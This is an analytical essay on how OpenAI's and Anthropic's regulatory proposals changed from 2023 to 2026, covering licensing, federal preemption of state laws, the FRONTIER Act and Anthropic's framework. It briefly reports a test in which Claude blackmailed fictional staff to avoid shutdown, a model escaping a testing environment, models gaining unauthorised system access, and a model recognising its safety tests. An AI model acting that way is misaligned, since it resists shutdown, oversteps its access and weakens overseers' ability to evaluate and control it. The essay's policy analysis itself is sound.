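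A month later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published documents, obtained by TIME from the European Commission, that seemed to confirm the suspicion. They showed OpenAI arguing in 2022 that the EU's planned AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", which would have imposed strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In a seven-page paper that September, the company asked legislators to drop an amendment covering systems whose output people might mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, and permission to make safety updates quickly without a long official assessment.

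OpenAI got much of what it wanted in the version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. That version did not contain the amendment or treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up OpenAI's message as "trust us to self-regulate".

OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views. It said it had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and had commented on the draft based on that experience. It said it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A spokesperson also told Perrigo that the company had backed the separate category for foundation models.

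OpenAI sent its paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony, so it could have changed its mind before he testified. But Altman was still objecting to the Act in May 2023, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat.

The two positions are also logically compatible. OpenAI said in the same post that it wanted light rules for the products it was selling and heavy rules for superintelligence. If the danger is concentrated in the most capable systems, a law that classes GPT-3 as high-risk regulates the wrong systems. But this combination is also the most convenient one for OpenAI, because it would get relief immediately and face the burden only later, if an agency were ever created.

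Some details don't fit the commercial reading well. A threshold at the frontier would have applied to OpenAI before almost any other company, and Altman told Senator Peter Welch that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI and Google, not on small startups. The exemption for open-source projects would have protected some of OpenAI's cheapest competitors. A cap on growth at the frontier would have hurt OpenAI most, since companies behind it could have kept catching up.

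Each of these points has a limit. The exemption protects a startup only while it stays behind the leaders, and the licence becomes a barrier just when the startup is ready to challenge them. The proposed cap had no number, date or draft law, so it committed OpenAI to nothing. Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, which reduces his personal motive but not the company's. On balance, the 2023 proposals are weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a real sacrifice for safety. Its actions when a licensing rule became a real possibility are better evidence of whether it would.

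### The Senate hearing of May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). He said that rules holding back American data, infrastructure or products would lead people to use better products from elsewhere. Asked whether NIST needed to set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

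Senator Brian Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not, and that some policy was good but could easily go too far. He added that he had become more afraid of this "as I've learned more about how the world works".

Cruz's question was loaded. He was asking about a European-style regime for AI in general, which a person could oppose while still wanting licences for a few superintelligence projects. Altman did not draw this distinction, although it had been central to his proposals in 2023. Cruz had just cited California's SB 1047 as an example of what he feared, calling it essentially a "DMV for AI model registration". That bill applied only to very large models and did not require an agency's approval. In his written testimony in 2023, Altman had asked the government to consider both registration and licensing.

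Fortune (2025) called the new testimony "worlds away" from the old. OpenAI has since gone further, asking that federal law override state AI laws. When Altman later met members of Congress, he asked them to fund AI model testing but not to require approvals, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

Two years of the ten-year forecast had passed and models had become more capable, so by the reasoning of 2023, licensing should have become more urgent. A change in the threat therefore doesn't explain the reversal. Fear of China alone doesn't explain it either, because Altman had already told Welch in 2023 that slowing American industry could let China move ahead, and he had supported licensing anyway.

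By then, more than 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and the committee's Republican majority wanted to remove rules, not write them. Peter Wildeford, whose comments appear in Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. A more charitable explanation is that Altman had lost faith in the government's ability to run a licensing system, which would be a good reason to drop the policy even if he still had the fear behind it. His remark about how the world works is consistent with that explanation, but he did not tell the senators what he had learned.

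## Federal law over state law: OpenAI's position from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI was already asking for federal rules in place of state ones when Altman called prior approval "disastrous" in May 2025. It had opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. The company has wanted a single national standard ever since, but the standard it favors has changed from voluntary cooperation in March 2025 to mandatory rules in September 2026.

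### Voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief

In its 13 March 2025 comments on the White House's planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed exempting AI companies from some state regulations if they worked with the federal government. Lehane (2025) counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year. Under his proposal, the Commerce Department would work with companies "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" to test models and learn about their risks. In return, the companies would receive liability protections, "including preemption from state-based regulations" on the security of frontier models. His example of such a regulation was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier.

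The main danger described in this document is that China will overtake the United States in AI. Lehane wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how narrow the American lead had become. He listed American state laws among China's strategic advantages, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He mentioned misuse briefly, when he asked the government to share classified intelligence about cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. His case for preemption does not mention loss of control, one of the dangers behind OpenAI's 2023 licensing plan.

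OpenAI's request follows from the danger it describes if state laws really slow American companies down. A fear of losing control of AI would not support the same request, because a voluntary scheme does not bind companies that decline to join, and those most likely to decline are the ones a government with that fear would most want to examine.

Congress soon considered a proposal even more favourable to the companies, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws with no federal safety rules to replace them. It was part of a budget bill, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. After that vote, supporters of preemption had good reason to offer something in return.

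On 12 August, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) published a post about a letter it had sent to Governor Newsom. In the letter, OpenAI asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the EU's code of practice. OpenAI already had such an agreement and had signed the code.

The EU code is considerably stronger than the CAISI alternative. It covers loss of control and incident reporting, so it could replace much of a state safety law, although Californian officials could not enforce it. OpenAI described its work with CAISI as evaluating abilities relevant to national security, which does not replace a published safety framework or protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI's choice of the EU code is a little surprising, since Lehane had complained in March that some state bills copied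 European regulation and so helped China.

SB 53 as Newsom signed it applies this idea only narrowly, by letting officials accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports. In December 2025 President Trump tried a different route with Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, and Lehane had acknowledged in a March footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

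### Reverse federalism

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that was much more demanding than its earlier plan. Khan (2026) reproduced it with a critical commentary in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under what OpenAI called "reverse federalism", states would first develop similar laws, then Congress would turn their common features into a national law and preempt state rules on the same risks. The templates were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor Pritzker had not yet signed.

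Under the blueprint, companies would have to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents, secure their model weights and hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI also dropped its 2025 request for liability protection. It wrote instead that the law should preserve accountability for severe harms and not provide "blanket safe harbors".

The most important addition was a requirement that the most capable models undergo evaluation by CAISI before public release, which would take effect once CAISI had enough expertise. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. But CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

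OpenAI had also changed how it described the danger. The blueprint covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI thought recursive self-improvement might be the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade.

The compulsory test at the center of OpenAI's proposal is poorly suited to AI that improves itself, which could become dangerous inside the company before any public release. For internal systems, OpenAI proposed periodic assessments by certified outsiders, who would pass their findings to CAISI. That would give the government a warning but no new power to act on it. The compulsory test is better suited to misuse, since most criminals can't use a model until its developer releases it.

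Khan focuses on whether the plan could work. She points out that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although the model evaluation duties, whistleblower protections and liability rule all depend on the term. Defining a "critical safety incident" could also take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later nobody had settled which incidents companies must report. Scientists also don't yet have an accepted way to measure the risk from loss of control or recursive self-improvement.

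OpenAI says CAISI should develop the measurements with the companies. Khan accepts that the companies must contribute, because they employ most of the experts, but she wants CAISI to publish its methods and have the final say. Otherwise, she argues, a neutral statute that relies on the industry's own benchmarks would be "in effect, an industry regime". Her concern resembles Stigler's, except that the industry would gain influence through a technical manual that few legislators will read.

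Khan also objects strongly to the deadline rule. CAISI would be most likely to miss a deadline when several companies had powerful models ready at once, so the rule would fail when the public needed it. She suggests a time-limited extension as the default, which seems clearly better and would not give CAISI a permanent veto. The remaining checks in OpenAI's plan, disclosure and lawsuits, cannot undo a catastrophe.

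She also questions the reliance on private auditors. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them directly, without depending on the companies for fees. OpenAI might reply that the government would struggle to hire enough experts, but private auditors would have to hire from the same small group, and OpenAI wanted CAISI to help create the auditing profession from almost nothing.

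### The FRONTIER Act

Two days after the blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading companies twice a year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the freeze could cover the California, New York and Illinois laws. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

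The White House was negotiating separately with Congress. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported on 12 June that the talks would have traded limits on some state AI laws for support on child-safety legislation. A coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI the same day. OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to care how much power the states kept, whatever it thought about frontier safety.

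On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties grow with the size of the company:

- All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, as the think-tank publication Policy Gradients summarises the bill.
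- A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. "Large" means that over three years the company took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must let a federally licensed organisation assess its safeguards at least every six months.

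The six-monthly assessment goes beyond the compliance audit in Illinois because the federal assessor would judge whether the safeguards are *adequate*, which the bill defines as sufficient to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose, though SB 53 has none. A 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 billion, so a model that carried this risk would pass if its expected benefits were $101 billion.

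Unlike OpenAI's blueprint, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's release, development or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, after which the Secretary could renew it. This power would deal with a self-improving system in the laboratory much better than a test before release. No other official, including the president, could use another legal route to halt a model on that ground, which would give companies some protection from improvised orders.

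One sponsor, Erin Houchin, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, but she did not name the developer (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In August, her co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems because of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

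LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), in a copy from 9 September, lists no action on the bill after its introduction and same-day referral to two House committees. Eleven other or related AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By early December Congress had not passed a national standard. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thought the new Congress, with Democrats controlling both chambers from January, might pass a national standard.

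### "The AI policy window is open"

OpenAI went further on 9 September 2026 with *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), in which Lehane called for mandatory federal rules based on what models can do and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. He also supported international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. He did not name a federal bill or mention preemption. He wrote that states should keep raising their standards until Congress acted, and that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place".

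He endorsed four California bills on the same day:

- SB 813, to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks
- AB 1405, on the registration, independence and accountability of AI auditors
- SB 1119, on age checks, audits and parental controls for young people's use of companion chatbots
- AB 1864, to make suppliers of synthetic DNA and the machines that produce it follow federal screening standards

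Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of these bills and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities.

The endorsements are modest evidence that OpenAI has changed its mind. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI could influence only whether the governor signed them. Auditors and DNA suppliers would bear much of the burden of AB 1405 and AB 1864. SB 1119 would impose real duties on OpenAI, though the company already offers parental controls and other protections for teenagers. But AB 1864 fits one threat model well, because an amateur who has learned from AI how to make a virus still has to buy the DNA.

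Six days later, at a roundtable with legislators, Lehane supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. OpenAI had asked for one in general terms in June, but supporting a requirement in an actual bill is a firmer commitment. The Secretary's power to suspend a model would be harder for OpenAI to support, because in June it wanted developers to keep the final decision on release.

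OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

| | Danger that OpenAI stressed | Federal rules it wanted | What would happen to state rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | China overtaking the United States | Voluntary testing and information-sharing | Companies that took part would be exempt |
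| August 2025 | China gaining from conflicting state laws | A voluntary CAISI agreement, or the EU code | California would accept either as compliance |
| June 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, self-improving AI | Mandatory tests and audits, with no power to block release | Federal law would override them once a framework was in place |
| September 2026 | Rapid capability growth, misalignment, self-improving AI | Mandatory rules based on capabilities | States would keep legislating until Congress acted |

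### Testing the argument for preemption

OpenAI's case for preemption, put together from these documents, has four premises:

1. The states are passing many laws that conflict.
2. Complying with them costs enough to matter.
3. A federal law can do the same job.
4. A rival, China, gains from whatever delay the state laws cause.

OpenAI's numbers for the first premise exaggerate the problem. The 781 bills it cited in March 2025 and the roughly 1,000 it cited that August were proposals on all kinds of AI questions, and most bills never become law. By the summer of 2026, three states had passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. All three laws use the same compute threshold and nearly the same list of dangers. Where they differ, a company can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest rule. For example, a developer that reports an ordinary incident within New York's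 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline.

OpenAI's own argument for reverse federalism further weakens the first premise. If the states have reached a "meaningful consensus", as the company wrote in June 2026, there is less of a patchwork to remove. Conflict between state laws is mostly a future risk, since New York's financial regulator may write further rules and states could adopt incompatible audit standards.

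The second premise depends on how many states pass distinctive laws. Suppose, with invented figures, that each such law costs a developer $1 million a year. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the heaviest state duties, three laws would be a nuisance, taking 0.6% of revenue, but fifty would be a serious burden, taking 10%. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that "large firms can absorb those costs" and that small teams often cannot, but the state laws already reserve their heaviest duties for large firms.

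The claim about China is the weakest part of OpenAI's argument. State disclosure laws do burden American companies more than Chinese ones, but publishing a framework and reporting an incident do not delay a model's release. A mandatory federal test before release might, so if every delay helped China, the argument would count more heavily against OpenAI's own plan of June 2026 than against SB 53. By September Lehane was arguing that strong safeguards are "not a concession against innovation", because people will not adopt technology they do not trust. That view is reasonable, but it removes much of the reason to think that state safeguards help China.

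So OpenAI's argument depends mostly on the federal law that would replace the state laws. Even if the state laws conflict, are expensive and benefit China, that is a reason to replace them with something better, and not to remove them without a replacement unless they do more harm than good.

### Preemption before the replacement works

Congress can preempt a state law on the day an act takes effect, but a federal testing agency takes years to build. Khan considers this gap the main hazard in OpenAI's blueprint, because preemption could begin long before anyone had worked out the measurements, definitions and audit standards.

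A rough calculation shows how long a gap would be tolerable. Let *s* be the share of a risk that state laws remove each year, *f* the larger share that working federal rules would remove, *H* the number of years under consideration, and *d* the delay before the federal rules work. Immediate preemption is better than leaving the states alone if

d < H × (1 − s/f)

In the invented figures used earlier for Google's position, the state law removes 6% and a binding federal rule removes 15%. With those figures, preemption is worthwhile over three years if the federal rules start working within about 1.8 years. If they take as long as the rules on cyber incidents, preemption is clearly harmful.

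Congress could do better than either by leaving the state laws in force until the federal duties begin. With a delay of one year, the yearly reductions add up to 18 percentage points under state law alone, 30 under immediate preemption and 36 if the state laws stay in force during the delay. Under the third option, companies would face one more year of laws that OpenAI says it supports. The calculation treats every year as equally dangerous, but anyone who believes, as Lehane does, that the time to set up safeguards is running out should be especially unwilling to go without any rules for part of that time.

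OpenAI seemed to recognise this in its policy agenda of 3 June 2026, which supports preemption "with a comprehensive federal framework in place". When preemption would begin depends on what "in place" means. A framework might be in place when the president signs the act, or only when CAISI can test a model.

The FRONTIER Act is uncomfortably close to the first reading. Its section on state laws would take effect on enactment, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire their auditors. The Secretary could use emergency power in the meantime, but only if somebody noticed an imminent catastrophe, and published frameworks and audits are two ways to notice one. SB 53 might not lapse, because the Act bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a court might decide that duties already in force are not new. Adding a few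 words on timing to the Act would settle the question without a lawsuit.

The bill could also leave some developers permanently without disclosure and audit duties concerning catastrophic risk. It would stop states from imposing such duties on the developer of any AI model, but the federal duties would apply only to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms let a company build a dangerous model below the threshold, neither the bill nor the states could impose these duties on it. States could still apply general laws and regulate how people use the model. A threshold based on capabilities, which OpenAI requested in September, would largely avoid this gap.

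A related weakness is the blueprint's phrase "the same frontier safety risks", which sets the scope of preemption. Khan expects years of litigation over the phrase unless Congress defines it precisely. To OpenAI's credit, the scope is narrower than in many other proposals, since states could still regulate subjects such as child safety and electricity. Preemption of this kind would do little harm if the federal rules were already working.

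### Why OpenAI's position changed

OpenAI says its position changed because AI did. The details of its September requests are good evidence for this. In June the company wanted to report critical incidents involving *deployed* models. By September it wanted developers to notify victims when a model still in development or testing breaks through another organisation's security and gains access to its systems. One would expect that request after a summer in which legislators were discussing an escape from a test environment. In August OpenAI had also said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for "extreme caution".

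The chronology only partly fits this explanation. OpenAI proposed mandatory federal evaluation on 2 June, weeks before the escape that Houchin described and two months before the announcement about Astra, so those events of July and August can't have caused the largest single change, from voluntary to compulsory testing. Models had already improved during the previous year, though, and OpenAI wrote in June that it saw early signs of AI speeding up its own development.

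Politics better explains what OpenAI did in June. The 99 to 1 vote had shown little support for overriding the states without giving anything in return. Three states were also adopting similar laws at the time, so OpenAI could expect to face safety rules whatever it said. Offering to put those rules into federal law was probably its best chance of getting preemption. The approaching elections were another reason to hurry, since a Congress controlled by Democrats might write stricter rules. Lehane, however, said he wanted a law before the old Congress adjourned because of the pace of AI.

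A third explanation is that OpenAI supports rules it already meets. It had a published safety framework, a CAISI agreement and a signature on the EU code, so a law imposing similar requirements on every developer would cost it little and might cost a less prepared competitor more. This helps explain why OpenAI's blueprint was most detailed about duties that already had precedents and didn't propose letting anyone block a release. It doesn't explain why the company dropped its request for liability protection, since going without that protection could be extremely expensive. It also doesn't explain OpenAI's support for new outside audits, unless the company expects them to be lenient.

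These explanations are compatible and seem to account for different parts of OpenAI's position. Politics probably made the company willing to accept binding rules, and the events of the summer made it ask for stricter ones. Its existing practices and commercial interests may explain the limits of what it supported.

The Congress that meets in January 2027 could provide better evidence. If Democrats propose mandatory testing without preempting state laws, a company that mainly wants to prevent catastrophes should still support the bill, though it may object to the paperwork. A company that accepted federal rules only to get preemption would have much less reason to support it.

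## Transparency first, then independent testing: Anthropic's case

Anthropic's requests to government have changed over time somewhat as OpenAI's have. In July 2023 Dario Amodei asked the US Senate to require that models pass safety tests before release. In 2025 the company asked only that developers disclose how they manage risk. In June 2026 it called for independent testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

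### The dangers Anthropic describes

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted AI's risks by when he expected them. Bias and misinformation were already present. Within two or three years, people might use AI to cause large-scale destruction, above all with biological weapons. Later, people might struggle to control highly autonomous systems, which at the extreme could threaten humanity as a whole. Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the next two or three years. He thought the later risks were too abstract to legislate on directly, and that work on the nearer ones would be good practice.

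Amodei's warning about biology came from a six-month study Anthropic ran with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Models in 2023 could supply some of this knowledge, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from their rate of improvement, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it by 2025 or 2026 unless companies added safeguards. He offered further details only in private, so the public could not check the extrapolation.

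The forecast was roughly right by Anthropic's measurements. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that by mid-2025 models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thought they were approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree in a field other than biology through the whole process.

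Amodei's argument about who would use this help is more original. Someone who can make a pathogen today is usually a trained scientist with a career to lose, while people who want to kill strangers at random usually lack the skill. AI could supply it. As an invented example, if 2,000 people in the world wanted to start a plague and one in a thousand of them could do it, a model that raised the share to one in ten would turn two potential attackers into 200. Amodei also gives the best objection, that such people may not have the patience for a project that takes months. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as it became possible, but he sees a serious risk over several years.

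On loss of control, Amodei rejects the claim that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. He worries instead that training produces many strange behaviours, some of which will be persistent and destructive. In one laboratory test, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. Critics have called such experiments artificial, but Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed.

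In June 2026, Anthropic named four risks, adding cyberattacks and automated research to these two. Amodei had mentioned cyberattacks in 2023, but now he had a striking example. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

### Why disclosure came first

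In the essay that accompanied Anthropic's June 2026 proposals, Amodei explains why the company had asked for so little until then. In 2023 and 2024 it could see that AI might one day help to kill millions of people, but not exactly how the danger would appear or how to test for it. A detailed law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the main risks. He draws on Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements, he writes, the ones that matter very little are likely to consume 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Such flaws would be harder to fix in a law than in a company's own policy.

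Disclosure seemed to avoid this problem. If developers had to publish their safety procedures and test results, and report serious incidents, everyone would learn where the dangers lay, and legislators could write narrower and better rules. The plan works only if the evidence appears early enough for legislators to write those rules in time.

California's disclosure law took effect 15 months after the veto of SB 1047. In March 2025, Anthropic told the state's working group on frontier AI that powerful AI might arrive as early as the end of 2026. That left as little as 21 months to collect the evidence, agree on what it meant, pass a second law and set up an agency to enforce it. Amodei himself compares legislators to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* known for his slowness. If he is right about how soon powerful AI will arrive and how slowly Congress acts, Anthropic's plan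 was always likely to run out of time.

Some dangers give longer warnings than others. Models were already helping a little with biology in 2023, about two years before Anthropic judged that it needed stronger safeguards. A model that hides its aims may give no warning. In January 2026 Amodei acknowledged that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of its safety tests as tests, so a developer could publish a reassuring but wrong result in good faith.

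Disclosure laws had little to do with the warning that changed Anthropic's position. SB 53 was in force by April 2026, but Anthropic had been publishing its test results for years and would almost certainly have announced what Mythos could do without the law. Such laws matter more for companies that would rather keep a discovery like this secret.

Amodei also gives a different reason for starting with transparency, that such measures "felt like all that was possible". Anthropic was right not to ask for stricter rules if they would have missed their target, but if they were merely unpopular, the company was settling for less than it thought necessary.

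The 2023 testimony fits the second explanation better. Amodei told the senators that Congress could require tests at regular checkpoints during training and again before release, and could forbid the release of models that failed. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially and that the slowdown "may be a necessary outcome". He knew the science of testing was immature and asked for research money to go with the tests, so he believed then that governments could begin testing before the science matured. He leaves this request out of his 2026 account.

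### The transparency framework and the state laws

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) appeared on 7 July, six days after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. In it, Anthropic proposed that the largest developers publish a plan for managing severe risks, certify that they were following it, and release each model with a summary of their tests on it. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so that existing whistleblower laws would protect an employee who exposed the lie. Anthropic suggested that the rules might cover, for example, companies with about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending.

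The proposal did not include outside testing. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months. The proposal required plans to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and misaligned AI, but not cyberattacks, which became Anthropic's main example of danger nine months later. This omission partly supports Amodei's view that early rules miss their target.

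When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, its main argument was that, without a law, competition could give companies with increasingly powerful models growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. Amodei later gave the example of Anthropic's filters that detect and block answers useful for making biological weapons, which account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. A company that spends $1 billion a year running such models could save about $50 million by switching the filters off.

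SB 53 does not stop a company from abandoning its commitments, because the company can revise its published plan. As Anthropic wrote in December 2025, the law means that companies can no longer do so "quietly". Publicity may be enough to deter a company whose customers care about safety, but it is less of a threat to one whose customers care mostly about price.

By then the bill was also weaker than its sponsor had intended. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and counted some kinds of safety incident only if they caused harm. Earlier in September legislators had removed a requirement for third-party audits, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. The change to incident reports matters most for Amodei's argument. If thieves copy a model's weights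 and have not yet hurt anyone, officials should hear about it while they can still act. Anthropic asked for more detailed disclosure of tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules, but it did not ask in its endorsement for the audit requirement to be restored.

Anthropic later supported New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments to the Illinois audit requirement addressed concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Legislators also delayed the start of the audit requirement from 2027 to 2028. In June 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI was likely if current trends continued for another year or two, so it may arrive before the first audits begin.

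### The Advanced AI Framework

By June 2026 Anthropic had concluded that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". Anthropic (2026) wrote the Advanced AI Framework mainly for the US federal government. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

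Covered developers would publish a report at least every six months on the risks that remain after their safeguards. Readers of the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as they would with the company's full information. This standard is much stricter than a duty to publish a summary.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the developer's most capable models, question its staff, and publish a review, noting any disagreements. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information.

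Developers would have to protect model weights and the whole development environment against outsiders and their own staff. They would test those defences regularly and tell the government what kinds of weakness they found.

Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $7 billion that October. At that rate, Anthropic took in $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, about every 75 minutes.

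The framework offers several designs for the blocking power. In the main one, a government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

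The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggests that legislators could require the agency to go to court for these remedies and forbid it to act on its own judgement of the risk. Adopting both limits would be a large concession to the fear of government overreach, because the agency would be powerless if the company and its evaluator were both wrong.

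Anthropic had reason to share that fear. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts how the June 2026 export-control order restricted the company's new model, Fable 5, within days of its release. Under the framework, the government would have needed one of the four grounds to restrict the model, and Anthropic could have asked for a fast court review.

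The framework is weak on dangers that arise inside a company. It calls for risk reports to account for models that developers use only internally, and the term "deployment" may be broad enough to let the agency stop such use. But it has no equivalent of the checks during training that Amodei requested in 2023, although automated research is one of the four risks it covers.

The framework's definition of a critical safety incident leaves another gap. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Under the framework, a developer would have to report a break-in like that only if it caused catastrophic harm, injured someone, or involved stolen weights or a model deceiving its own developer. OpenAI did better on this point that September, when it asked that developers notify the victims of such break-ins. Anthropic's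 definition does improve on SB 53 in one respect, by covering any theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

Anthropic opposes federal preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Even then, it wants preemption to cover only the specific functions Congress has taken over, and it does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits under state law. This is stricter than OpenAI's position of the same month, which set no such minimum.

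The second half of the framework asks governments to prepare for attacks. It would require companies that make custom DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In his January essay, Amodei cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Anthropic also wants early-warning systems for new pathogens, stockpiles of respirators, and enough staff to handle 10 to 100 times as many software vulnerabilities as today. These measures would help even if the attacker used a foreign model or one too small for the framework to cover. Anthropic admits that it has far less to suggest for loss of control.

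### Three imagined developers

All figures in this table are invented.

| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a well-funded newcomer | 2 × 10^26 operations | $20 million | $2 billion | Yes |
| B, a mid-sized company | 5 × 10^25 operations | $300 million | $700 million | No |
| C, a large maker of biology software | 5 × 10^24 operations | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | No |

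The framework covers Developer A because of its spending, although the developer has hardly any customers. That is sensible, since a model can be dangerous before it earns money. The heaviest duties in the state laws depend on revenue, so Developer A would escape them.

Developer B uses five times the threshold amount of computation but falls below the financial threshold, so it is exempt. Its model might help an amateur virologist about as much as A's would. The exemption protects B from costs it may struggle to afford, but the public bears the risk. B would have met the $100 million revenue threshold that Anthropic suggested in July 2025.

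Developer C has plenty of money, but its specialised model falls below the computation threshold, even though that model could be the most dangerous of the three for biological weapons. Anthropic says a threshold based on capabilities may make sense over time, and Developer C's case is a good reason to adopt one now.

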